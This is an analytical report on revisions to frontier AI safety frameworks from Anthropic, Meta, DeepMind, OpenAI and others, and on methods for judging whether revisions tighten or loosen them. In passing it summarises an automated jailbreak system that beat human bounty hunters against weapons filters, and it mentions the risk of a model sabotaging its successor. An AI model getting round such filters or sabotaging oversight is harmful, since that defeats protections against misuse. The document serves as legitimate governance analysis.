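Requiring a published analysis may delay a release even though it can't block one. If Anthropic finishes a model before the analysis, it has to wait or break a promise that anyone can check. Having to publish its reasoning may also lead the company to reason more carefully. But it can keep the promise by publishing a candid account of a high risk and releasing the model the same day. The requirement also applies only if Anthropic itself judges the new model to be "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

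For models used only inside the company, the promise is harder to check. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed. The 30 days run from that determination, not from when its staff start using the model. Outsiders who don't know the model exists can't tell that the analysis is late. Employees could, and the policy lets them report violations anonymously, with quarterly updates on those reports to the board. Extending a framework to internal use is still a gain, since a developer may run its most capable model internally for months, and a model that sabotages its successor would do so during internal use.

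Outside review under Anthropic's policy mostly checks the company's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February Risk Report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Outsiders usually get far less access. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published one review of the text it had received and another that took account of the expected changes. The reviews came out in May, more than two months after the report, so they could affect only later decisions.

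The reviews required by the policy follow a similar order. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report first. Anthropic then sends it to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report would be a significant tightening. Anthropic says it will try to move towards this, but hasn't promised to do it.

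The review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated research, and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version couldn't judge its conclusions. The redaction condition makes some sense, because a reviewer matters most when the public can't see the evidence. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, but it based that announcement on what it expected from future models. It could therefore argue that its next report, due by mid-February 2027, covers no highly capable model. Even if that report were heavily redacted, a review would then be compulsory only if the Trust used its power to demand one.

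### Anthropic's roadmap as a test case

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, also new in version 3.0, is a public list of safety goals with dates. Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments", so missing one isn't a breach, but it will openly grade itself against them. It hopes they will act as a "forcing function", getting departments to cooperate on work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. The company does commit to maintaining the roadmap, reporting whether it met the goals and setting new ones once it has met them.

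Anthropic logs each change on the roadmap page and keeps an archive, *Previous goals*, that preserves the wording and target date of goals it has completed or meaningfully changed. This makes the roadmap easier to trace than most frameworks.

| Goal | First target date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic later decided against a follow-up goal |
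| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April, with new dated goals |
| List the components and costs of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then marked completed |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared fulfilled on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July and retired on 19 October |
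| Build an internal system that finds jailbreaks as well as outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past its filters, and it wanted an internal method that could match or exceed what all of them could find together. It tested its automated system on eight questions from its bounty programme against three generations of its filters for biological weapons, giving 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

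An outsider can check that Anthropic announced this before the deadline, but not much else. Anthropic chose the comparison, judged the result, and has so far published only a summary, though it plans a longer post. The original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the reported test covered only biological ones. The result also shows that an automated attacker can find weaknesses in the filters in a couple of days. Anthropic has to find these weaknesses before it can fix them, but completing the goal doesn't show how many it has fixed.

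Anthropic's original goal was to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July it changed the deadline to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new version. If it revised the text internally on 1 March and deployed such a model on 1 July, the deadline would move from 30 May to 29 September. Anthropic called this a clarification, but under Zhu's rules it would count as loosening the trigger.

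When Anthropic retired the goal, it acknowledged that it had tested its arguments about alignment less than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. That is a sensible reason to stop an expensive check if the check could have caught a problem. The October roadmap has no dated goal under alignment, although Anthropic's policy says roadmaps will describe concrete plans in that area. Anthropic still plans to keep the public Constitution current and says it is reconsidering which alignment goals would be most effective.

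The postponed security project is more ambiguous. Anthropic said it was moving staff to broader security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It later said it had broadly achieved the goal but had not focused on the physical security controls in the original description. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), calls flexibility the policy's "fundamental design principle", and here that flexibility may have led to a better use of staff time. GovAI values the roadmap and the Risk Reports for their transparency but points out that both still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting.

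It is easier to tell whether a date has arrived than whether a model has crossed a threshold, which a company can dispute for months. But a date doesn't move when models improve faster than expected. Anthropic's roadmap treats early 2027 as the earliest plausible time for its models to automate the work of top research teams, and the company expected to have finished most of its goals by then. One goal is to monitor all its important AI development by 1 January 2027. In November, before that deadline, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold. Under a rule like the one in its first policy, the missing safeguard could have held up further training. Now the deadline for monitoring stays the same, and missing it has no automatic effect on development.

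A self-set goal is also easier to change. The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, but the policy doesn't require this for changes to the roadmap. The company does say it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't meet them, and the public log makes it somewhat harder to weaken them quietly.

### How Anthropic adjusted the new rules

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic revised its thresholds and review rules four times. The changes in the table come from its policy page, but whether each one tightens or loosens the framework is a judgement based on the available wording.

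| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | The AI research threshold refers to a doubling of progress, not of researchers' productivity | Neutral if Anthropic always meant this; otherwise looser |
| 3.2 | The Trust can request outside reviews, approves the reviewers and gets regular briefings | Tighter |
| 3.3 | A new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.3 | "Refined" rules for analysing individual models between Risk Reports | Unclear from the description |
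| 3.4 | A new threshold for automated AI research | Probably looser |
| 3.4 | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser |
| 3.4 | A report can describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Slightly looser |
| 3.4 | Public reports must show where Anthropic has removed text | Tighter |
| 3.4 | Different outsiders can review different sections | Neutral to slightly looser |

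Anthropic says it changed both thresholds to track the danger better. The roadmap probably preserves the older wording for novel weapons, which describes models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.4 instead requires a model that can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Anyone who codes this change as simply tighter or looser has to decide whether the higher capability requirement matters more than the lower damage requirement.

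The research threshold is easier to judge. Version 3.0 compared progress with the pace of 2018 to 2024, while version 3.4 uses a baseline at least as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. If progress averaged 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024 but reached 14 during its fastest sustained stretch, doubling the baseline would give an old threshold of 20 points a year and a new one of at least 28. The change makes sense if the purpose is to isolate AI's effect on research, but it also lets models speed up progress more before the duties apply.

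The reporting changes are smaller. Anthropic used the full delay it is now allowed when it published a report on 14 August that covered events up to 15 July. A month's delay is a reasonable way to avoid rushed analysis, though the field can change a lot in that time.

### Meta's additions and DeepMind's version 3.1

Two other revisions from April 2026, Meta's and DeepMind's, are some of the best support for the ratchet claim. In Zhu's final codes, Meta's revision has 13 tightenings and 11 loosenings, and DeepMind's has 10 and 6.

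Meta had more room to improve than most companies. The Future of Life Institute found no internal or external audit function in Meta's previous framework, and no channel for employees to report concerns, so its 57 additions may reflect catching up as much as present ambition. The company also loosened its rule on releasing high-risk models. Readers would have had trouble weighing the additions against that change, because Meta's account didn't mention 34 of its 81 material changes, even in general terms.

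DeepMind's revision is a better example of tightening because its known changes affect when Google must act. The lower capability levels trigger an earlier assessment, which gives Google more time to prepare. Outsiders could check this if Google published the date each model reached a lower level. It is harder to judge how much the higher security standard for misuse adds, because Google's security levels were only recommendations in version 3.0. If that hasn't changed, a higher level shows what security Google thinks is needed but doesn't oblige Google to provide it.

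### How much the law already required

No one appears to have checked each addition against legal duties, but the overlap is large. The EU Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its final text appeared about ten weeks before Google, a signatory, added its manipulation threshold. The Future of Life Institute explains that the Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for risk, report on their models to the AI Office and include a changelog with each framework update.

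California's law has many of the same requirements. Large developers must describe their internal governance, their use of outside assessors and how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. Meta declined to sign the EU Code in 2025, so California's law is a more likely source than the Code for some of Meta's additions.

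Of the kinds of addition discussed here, the dated roadmap and Anthropic's promise to have outsiders publish comments on a whole Risk Report seem to go furthest beyond these rules. Most of the others address a subject on which the law also imposes a duty. However, California's law mainly sets the topics and leaves much of the substance to the developer. For example, a company must describe how it uses outside assessors but can decide how much influence to give them. A new heading in a framework may therefore be there only because the law required it, but an unusually demanding promise under that heading is still evidence of what the company chose to commit to.

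Additions made to comply with the law are weaker evidence that developers raise their own standards, but they are harder for developers to reverse. A company can drop a roadmap goal by recording the change in a log, whereas it has no power to repeal a statute. The two most ambitious additions are the least protected from reversal, because Anthropic keeps them in its voluntary policy rather than its compliance framework.

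## Combining many changes into one verdict

Meta's April 2026 revision contains 57 new commitments and a looser rule on releasing dangerous models. To judge whether the revision tightens or loosens the framework overall, someone has to decide how far the new commitments offset the looser rule. A *netting rule* is a method for combining many changes into one verdict. People who say that frameworks are tightening or loosening rarely state their netting rule, yet switching between two reasonable ones reverses the overall result for the seven developers.

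### Whether additions count

The 75% loosening share leaves out additions. Counting each addition as a tightening is at least as natural, because a new promise binds the developer to something it could previously skip, and Zhu would call that a tightening if it happened inside an existing commitment. The argument for leaving additions out is that a new promise to write a report doesn't replace a lost promise to stop training.

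Zhu doesn't publish totals on that basis, but you can get them by adding up the final counts for each revision. The last column of the table shows how much an average addition would have to count for the two sides to balance, if every loosening and tightening counts as 1. For all seven developers together, the figure is (230 − 77) ÷ 173 = 0.88.

| Developer | Loosened against tightened | Loosened against tightened plus added | Break-even value of an addition |
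|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 103 to 14 | 103 to 62 | 1.85 |
| OpenAI | 30 to 2 | 30 to 12 | 2.80 |
| Google DeepMind | 23 to 17 | 23 to 36 | 0.32 |
| Meta | 11 to 13 | 11 to 70 | None, because tightenings lead anyway |
| Microsoft | 9 to 4 | 9 to 12 | 0.63 |
| Naver | 11 to 4 | 11 to 13 | 0.78 |
| xAI | 43 to 23 | 43 to 45 | 0.91 |
| All seven | 230 to 77 | 230 to 250 | 0.88 |

The count of 77 tightenings is one higher than Zhu's stated total of 76 because of the discrepancy over DeepMind's version 3.0. Using 76 would not change any of the leads.

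Among existing commitments, loosenings outnumber tightenings by three to one, and six of the seven developers loosened more than they tightened. When additions are included, tightenings outnumber loosenings 250 to 230, and only Anthropic and OpenAI still loosened overall.

The reversal depends on Meta, which wrote a third of all the additions. Without its revision, loosenings lead again, by 219 to 180. Naver's narrow switch is also doubtful. According to Zhu, Naver's 2024 framework is public only as an English summary, so some of the nine "additions" in its revision may already have been in the full 2024 document. If three of them were, loosenings would lead in Naver's case too.

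For Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind together, most changes loosened commitments, whether or not additions are included. The three companies loosened 156 of the 189 existing commitments that they materially changed (83%), and those 156 are still 59% of the 266 changes when additions are included. But the combined result mainly describes Anthropic and OpenAI, because DeepMind's own result reverses when additions are included.

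The break-even values are more useful than either total, because few people think that an addition is worth exactly nothing or exactly as much as a loosening. To break even across all seven developers, the average new promise would have to be worth almost nine-tenths of the average lost or weakened one. That seems high, because an addition can be as slight as "we may consult outside experts", and many cover subjects on which the law already imposes duties. If half the additions were worth nothing and the rest were worth 1 each, loosenings would lead by 230 to about 164. But a few additions, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports, may be worth several ordinary changes.

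The loosening share also depends on how mixed changes are counted. Zhu codes them as loosenings, but if both mixed changes and additions are counted as tightenings, the share falls to 37% (177 of 479). The same coding sheet can therefore give a loosening share of 75%, 58%, 48% or 37%, even if everyone agrees on what each sentence means.

### Rules that don't treat all changes alike

Counting every change equally makes sense only if the important changes go in the same direction as the trivial ones. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. In an equal count, that loosening cancels out any tightening, even one that would keep a dangerous model off the market. An equal count does have the advantage that nobody can adjust the weights after seeing the result. Its result is also fairly robust for existing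 commitments, because the average tightening would have to matter three times as much as the average loosening for the two to balance.

The obvious remedy is to give important changes more weight. Meta's revision shows how much then depends on the weights. Among existing commitments, Meta has 11 loosenings and 13 tightenings. If the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" has weight *w* and every other change has weight 1, the revision becomes a loosening when

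10 + *w* > 13

so *w* has to exceed 3. Plenty of people would give the rule on releasing dangerous models more than three times the weight of an average commitment. When additions count, *w* has to exceed 60, and far fewer people would go that high. Weighting can rescue Anthropic's version 3.0 in the same way. With additions it has 56 loosenings against 30 tightenings, so someone who thought one of the additions worth more than 27 ordinary changes could call the rewrite a tightening.

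There is no agreed scale of importance, so someone who fears engineered pandemics will weight the changes differently from someone who fears losing control of an AI system, without either making an arithmetic mistake. Anyone who chooses the weights after reading the revision can also get the answer they want. It would help if people with no stake in the result fixed the weights beforehand and gave a range rather than one number. Scored rubrics have the same problem, because the choice of criteria acts as a set of weights. Stelling and colleagues marked xAI down on three criteria for dropping its promise of outside testing, which in effect gave that promise triple weight.

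A rule of *dominance* avoids weights by giving a verdict only when every change goes the same way. A revision that loosens five commitments and tightens none is a loosening, however much each commitment matters. But the rule almost never applies. Of the twelve revisions in Zhu's main count, it gives a verdict only on xAI's first, which contains a single change. If additions don't count, it also classes Anthropic's version 3.1 as a loosening, because all four changes to existing commitments loosened them. A developer could also avoid a verdict by tightening one trivial commitment while weakening twenty others.

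Another option is to compare the consequence commitments first and consider the other changes only if those commitments show no net change. The reasoning is that tests, reports and committees matter mainly because they can lead a company to hold back a dangerous model, so better reports don't make up for losing the duty to act. Under this rule, Anthropic's version 3.0 is clearly a loosening. Meta's revision probably is too, despite its 70 tightenings and additions, because it loosened the promise not to release high-risk models.

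But a developer can weaken a promise to stop without editing it. If Anthropic makes its research threshold harder to cross, or Meta narrows the range of models its framework covers, the promised consequences apply in fewer cases even though their wording hasn't changed. Anyone who uses this rule therefore has to treat the trigger and the scope as part of the promise. A single revision can also weaken some consequences and strengthen others. Anthropic's version 2.0, for example, softened the immediate pause but made the deletion of insecure weights more certain.

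Giving extra weight to changes in what a developer must do about a test result would not obviously settle the overall dispute either. In Zhu's final codes, these make up 60 of the 480 material changes, but the published tables don't show how many of the 60 are loosenings. If each one counted five times, and additions were included, at least 33 of the 60 would have to be loosenings for loosening to lead overall. Anyone could get the actual number from Zhu's released coding sheet.

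The most cautious approach is to describe the direction of change in each category and give no total. For the revision of Anthropic's policy from version 2.2 to 3.0, such a profile might look like this, though the directions are matters of judgement.

| Category | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic dropped its list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, and added a threshold for sabotage by widely trusted AI systems | Mixed |
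| Trigger | Reports every three to six months replaced full assessments after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning and similar work | Looser when progress is fast |
| Consequence | Anthropic dropped the general pause and the deletion of weights, and tied its remaining promises to delay to competitors | Looser |
| Outside involvement | Plans for security audits moved elsewhere in vaguer terms, and outside review of some reports became compulsory | Mixed |
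| Disclosure | Anthropic added Risk Reports and a dated roadmap | Tighter |

This profile tells a reader much more than "93% loosened". It shows that Anthropic's commitments on what it will disclose improved and its commitments on when it will stop weakened, so readers can look at whichever matters more to them. But it doesn't show whether the framework as a whole got stricter, which is what most people ask. Many readers will simply count the rows, which repeats the equal count with five large units instead of 86 small ones.

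### What each version would require in the same situation

A reviewer can also skip the individual edits and compare what each version would require in a particular case. Suppose a company has an unreleased model that crosses the company's threshold for help with known biological weapons. Expert attackers can still get past the filters, and the weights are less secure than the required standard. A rival has already released a similar model with clearly weaker safeguards than the framework requires.

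The middle column of the table gives the answer to that question for five versions or groups of versions. The right-hand column gives the answer for the same situation, except that the company can't tell how good the rival's safeguards are.

| Framework | The rival's safeguards are plainly weak | The rival's safeguards are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | Pause training and hold the model back | The same |
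| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 | May lower the required safeguards, so it could release the model | Hold the model back until interim measures give equal assurance, and pause training of any model at least as capable until the security is ready |
| Anthropic 3.0 | Keep protection against biological misuse at the old level 3 standard, so hold the model back, but training can continue | The same |
| OpenAI beta | Hold the model back until OpenAI judges the remaining risk to be medium or lower, but development can continue if that risk is no more than high | The same |
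| OpenAI 2 | May relax its requirements if it stays more protective than the rival and judges that overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise | Hold the model back until OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient, but development can continue |

When the rival is plainly careless, Anthropic's version 1.0 is the strictest. Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's beta come next, because both rule out a release but not further training. OpenAI's second version ranks below them, and Anthropic's versions 2.0 to 2.2 come last because they have a similar exit clause with fewer conditions. So Anthropic's version 3.0, the standard example of a weakened framework, is in this case stricter than the version it replaced.

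The footnote about careless competitors that GovAI quotes from the second version explains this. The minimum standard against chemical and biological misuse in version 3.0 has no such exception, and Anthropic mentions no change to this in its summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3. The advantage may be small in practice, since the policy doesn't specify what Anthropic must do if it falls below the standard. Still, releasing the model would break a promise under version 3.0 and might not have under version 2.2.

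The ranking changes if the rival's safeguards are unknown. Anthropic couldn't use the footnote without evidence about a particular competitor, so version 2.2 required it to hold the model back and pause training. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 therefore move from last place to second, ahead of version 3.0. OpenAI's second version becomes about as strict as its beta on releases, because the second version's exit also depends on evidence about the rival.

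Changing other facts also changes the ranking. If the company's tests are also inconclusive, version 1.0 loses its lead to versions 2.0 to 2.2, which put the burden of proof on Anthropic.

If the danger is automated AI research rather than biological weapons, version 3.0 falls to last place. Its minimum standard doesn't cover that danger, and Anthropic would not have to delay if a careless rival were already in the market. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* describes the whole policy in roughly this way, reporting that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. That description fits the research case but is too broad for biological weapons. It also leaves out Anthropic's promise to match its competitors or delay if all of them are careful.

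These results weaken Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite, because version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards when a competitor was careless. The rewrite reduced Anthropic's obligations most in cases where the company doesn't know how careful its competitors are, which is probably the usual situation.

A scenario test misses changes to reports, reviews or whistleblowing unless the scenario involves them. Choosing scenarios is also a form of weighting. Someone who thinks careless rivals are almost certain will care most about the middle column and may conclude that version 3.0 lost little on biological weapons, while someone who expects companies to know little about each other's safeguards will conclude that it lost a lot. But it is easier to argue about which situations are likely than about whether a lost promise to pause is worth 5 or 50 ordinary changes. The test also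 makes a reader combine the clauses that would apply together, such as a promise and the footnote exit that cancels it, which a spreadsheet might list in separate rows.

### What counts as one change

Any count of changes depends on how the text is divided into commitments. For example, Zhu puts three passages from Meta's old framework in a single row for its release rule and codes that row as one loosening. The passages are the label "Do not release", an instruction to reduce the risk to moderate levels, and a sentence promising not to release the model externally.

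A coder who gave each passage its own row and coded all three as loosenings would turn Meta's 11 loosenings and 13 tightenings into a tie at 13. Another coder might notice that Meta now requires safeguards to be "defined, implemented and validated" and code the passage about reducing risk as a tightening, which would make the result 12 loosenings and 14 tightenings. Splitting a commitment can therefore change the direction of a code as well as the number of codes, because the rule that counts a mixed change as a loosening no longer applies to its separate parts.

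Splitting rows matters much less when most of a revision's changes go in the same direction. One of Zhu's rows for Anthropic's version 2.2 contains four promises, which are not to train comparable models without adequate security, to monitor capabilities during training, to pause if necessary, and to warn staff that a pause might happen. Counting that row as four loosenings instead of one would change the totals for version 3.0 from 56 loosenings and 4 tightenings to 59 and 4.

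Zhu tested how the choice of unit affects a different measure, the share of changes that developers' own accounts don't fully identify. Across the eight revisions with such accounts, the share is 64% if each commitment counts separately. Grouping the changes by framework section leaves 170 units. The share is then 49% if a section counts as identified whenever the account identifies any change in it, and 58% if a section counts as unidentified when the account misses more than half its changes. Zhu reports no similar check for the loosening share, though the released data would probably allow one.

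The unit of counting also lets developers influence the score. A duty split into five bullet points may count as five additions, whereas the same duty in one sentence counts as one. Developers probably don't write with Zhu's codebook in mind, but they might if regulators or journalists began to rely on the score. Counting by section or topic would reduce this problem, but it would hide a serious loss in a section that otherwise improved.

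### Promises that were doing nothing

Removing a promise loosens a framework only if the promise required something. To check, one can delete the promise from the old framework and look for a situation in which the company would then have been free to act differently. If there is none, the removal should not count as a loosening.

Some promises fail because the company can't carry them out. Anthropic's first policy called for tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the level that worried it. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence. Relaxing the requirement loosened the policy on paper but may have had almost no effect on safety, because the public wasn't getting that margin anyway.

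A promise can also add nothing because the company could escape it whenever it mattered. Karnofsky makes a version of this argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. People still easily got the impression, he says, that the company was "binding [itself] to the mast". On his account, version 3.0 removed a commitment that was weaker than it looked.

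The old promise required more than the new one in the scenario with unknown safeguards, so that argument goes too far if it implies that the old promise was redundant.

Readers also disagree about what such promises meant. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, two people argue over an earlier piece that described commitments to delay development "if needed" until safeguards are ready. One points out that the piece also discusses escape clauses and government action. The other accepts that it doesn't explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thinks it would be strange to assume an exception whenever other groups aren't delaying. Coders with these two readings would agree that the promise was gone but disagree about how much its removal loosened the framework.

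New and surviving promises can be redundant too. Microsoft's promise to discuss its framework at least every twelve months now adds little to the EU Code, which asks signatories to assess their frameworks that often. The old six-month promise went beyond the Code. Some overlap is useful, though, and a coder who dismissed every overlapping promise would miss this. If a company argues its way out of one promise, another that usually leads to the same action still gives some protection.

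### When the text stays the same and the models improve

About 230 of the commitments that Zhu traced did not materially change, so the loosening share excludes them. But even an unedited commitment can protect people less as the models it covers become more dangerous.

Take some invented numbers. A thousand people a year try to get a model to help them make a weapon, the filters stop 99% of them, and 1% of those who get help succeed. The expected number of successes is

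1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year

If a better model raises the success rate of the people it helps to 10%, the same filters allow one success a year, ten times as many. The filters would have to stop 99.9% of attempts to bring the number back to 0.1 a year. A developer that promised to keep its filters at 99% would have kept its promise despite the increase. Anthropic's minimum standard for biological misuse is this kind of promise, since it refers to the safeguards the company already had.

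A promise about outcomes takes more work to keep as models improve, even if nobody edits it. For example, in version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment to safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels". But it is much harder for outsiders to check whether a risk is acceptable than whether a filter stops 99% of attacks.

Fixed schedules similarly weaken as AI progress speeds up. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. If progress doubles in speed, as in the company's threshold for automated research, a six-month gap will contain as much progress as a year did before. The old trigger for reassessment, a fourfold rise in effective compute, would have prompted reassessments more often as progress sped up. Anthropic partly compensates by publishing analyses when it releases significantly more capable models.

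Even a rule that refers to the pace of progress can take effect late. In an amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, quoted by Zinner, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration in its development only afterwards. The research threshold partly allows for this by counting expected acceleration, and Anthropic declared it met on that basis eight days later. In the system card for its newest released model, dated the day before that declaration, Anthropic reported that the model had not met the threshold by itself, though the assessment was uncertain. A rule based only on finished models would therefore not yet have applied.

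Unchanged text can also become much more demanding within a few months, even after years of having little effect, if a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds. OpenAI published the second version of its framework in April 2025. On 1 September 2026 it placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which means that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said that this required stronger safeguards, although it had not rewritten the rule.

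The same wording may become harder to apply as models approach a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating entry-level research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had responded by promising, outside the policy, to write a sabotage report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing policy texts would miss both the growing uncertainty and the promise.

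A commitment can become stricter or weaker as models improve even if its text stays the same, and no netting rule can correct for this because there is no edit to count. A coder could at least record whether each unchanged commitment fixes a method, a schedule, an outcome or a threshold. Fixed methods and schedules tend to lose force as models improve, while fixed outcomes require more, and thresholds require more once a model crosses them. Judging whether the public is better protected also requires an estimate of how much more dangerous the models have become, and the frameworks can't provide that.

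### What a verdict should state

Anyone who says that a revision tightened or loosened a framework should state the rule used to combine the changes, the weights, and what counts as one change, and should report the result under the main alternatives. They should also say which changes most affect the result, so that a reader who thinks one of them is trivial, redundant or miscoded can see how much of the result would remain without it.

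For Anthropic's version 3.0, such a verdict could be that the company loosened 56 existing commitments and tightened four, with every change weighted equally. If additions count as tightenings, loosenings still outnumber tightenings 56 to 30, and the average addition would have to count as much as two loosenings to make the totals equal. Giving priority to consequence commitments also shows an overall loosening, mainly because Anthropic dropped the general pause and the promise to delete weights, but dominance gives no verdict. The main exception to the loosening is a model that helps with known biological weapons when a rival is clearly careless, which Anthropic had more freedom to release under the old policy.

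Meta's revision adds many commitments but relaxes the rule on releasing high-risk models, so "tighter" or "looser" alone doesn't describe it accurately. Among existing commitments, Meta tightened 13 and loosened 11, a margin so small that splitting one loosening into three rows can produce a tie. Counting additions as tightenings widens the margin to 70 to 11, but giving priority to the most consequential changes suggests that the framework became looser.

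## What repeated outside ratings show, and what they cannot

Experts can score a whole framework, then score it again after the next revision, which may suit anyone who doubts that separate edits can be added up fairly. Subtracting the first score from the second gives the direction of change without anyone having to compare the two texts. The scores also show how companies compare. But the subtraction gives the right answer only if nothing except the framework changed between the two dates.

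### Four reasons a score can move

Suppose a rater gives two criteria equal weight. A company gets 75% for how it tests its models and 25% for what it promises to do about the results, so its overall score is 50%. A year later, any of these could happen.

| What changed | Calculation | New result |
|---|---|---|
| The text: the company drops its promises about results | (75 + 0) ÷ 2 | 37.5% |
| The rubric: the rater now gives those promises three-quarters of the weight | 0.25 × 75 + 0.75 × 25 | 37.5% |
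| The graders: a stricter rater gives the same testing section 50% | (50 + 25) ÷ 2 | 37.5% |
| The set of companies: two stronger companies join | No change | Still 50%, but fourth place instead of second |

The framework loosened only in the first case, but someone who sees the score fall from 50% to 37.5% can't distinguish the first three cases. One way to check is to see whether scores also changed for companies that did not revise their frameworks. If they did, something other than the texts must have changed.

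### How SaferAI rescored xAI and Google DeepMind

For SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A framework gets 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, then two others checked all the scores.

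The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. They are low partly because SaferAI chose a demanding standard. A framework that combined the best provision any company had written for each criterion would still score only 54%. In an earlier version of the study, Anthropic scored 35% and the combined framework 52%, so a difference of a point or two means little. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

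SaferAI lists the changes that lowered a score for xAI and Google DeepMind, the two companies that revised their frameworks during the assessment. The main ones follow.

| Company | Change | Criteria on which the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Dropped the promise that outsiders would test its safeguards | Outside verification of safeguards; outside replication of tests; external auditors |
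| xAI, February to August 2025 | Replaced "would" with "may", including for notifying law enforcement, which it had promised to do immediately | Outside verification of safeguards; external auditors; escalation after incidents; information sharing |
| DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Stopped listing what its monitoring of released models would draw on | Monitoring whether safeguards still work |
| DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Said safety cases "may" be updated instead of "will" | Monitoring whether safeguards still work |
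| DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Made its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research less precise | Definition of thresholds; risk tolerance |
| DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Allowed itself to consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors | Risk tolerance |
| DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Removed the names of three councils | Committee that advises management on risk |

SaferAI doesn't say in this list how far each score fell. Some of the drops can be calculated from two July 2025 score sheets, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) and *Risk Governance* (2025), which give earlier scores on SaferAI's criteria for five companies. Between July and the later study, xAI's score fell from 50% to 10% on external auditors and from 75% to 50% on escalation. DeepMind's score fell from 50% to 10% on oversight by bodies other than the board, presumably because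 the new text no longer named its councils.

Large falls on single criteria can have very little effect on the total. External auditors make up half of the audit section, which is 20% of governance, which is a quarter of the overall score. The weight is therefore

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 2.5%

and xAI's fall of 40 points took only one point off its overall score. The advisory committee criterion, on which DeepMind had 90% in July, counts for about 0.8%. DeepMind could have lost all 90 points and dropped by less than one point overall.

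### The companies that changed nothing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published no new versions of their frameworks between the two sets of scores. The July sheets don't list the versions they cover, but OpenAI's framework dated from April 2025, and Anthropic's most recent revision, in May, had only amended a footnote about security.

| Company | New version in between? | Risk identification | Risk governance | Overall |
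|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | 5% to 22% | 23% to 16% | 18% to 16% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 17% to 22% | 16% to 12% | 20% to 20% |
| OpenAI | No | 27% to 32% | 38% to 35% | 33% to 33% |
| Anthropic | No | 28% to 26% | 48% to 49% | 35% to 34% |
| Meta | No | 33% to 23% | 15% to 15% | 22% to 21% |

Both revised frameworks' governance scores fell, as one would expect from SaferAI's list. But OpenAI's governance score fell by three points, nearly as much as DeepMind's four, even though OpenAI had changed nothing. On risk identification, OpenAI's score rose by the same amount as DeepMind's, and Meta's fell by ten points.

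The scores on individual criteria give more reason for doubt. SaferAI attributes xAI's lower escalation score to weaker wording. Anthropic's score on the same criterion also fell, from 75% to 50%, although it hadn't changed the relevant text. xAI's wording did get weaker, but SaferAI may also have started to judge escalation procedures more strictly, and we can't tell how much each contributed to xAI's fall. Five of Anthropic's twenty governance scores moved by 25 points, three up and two down. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its governance total rose by only one point.

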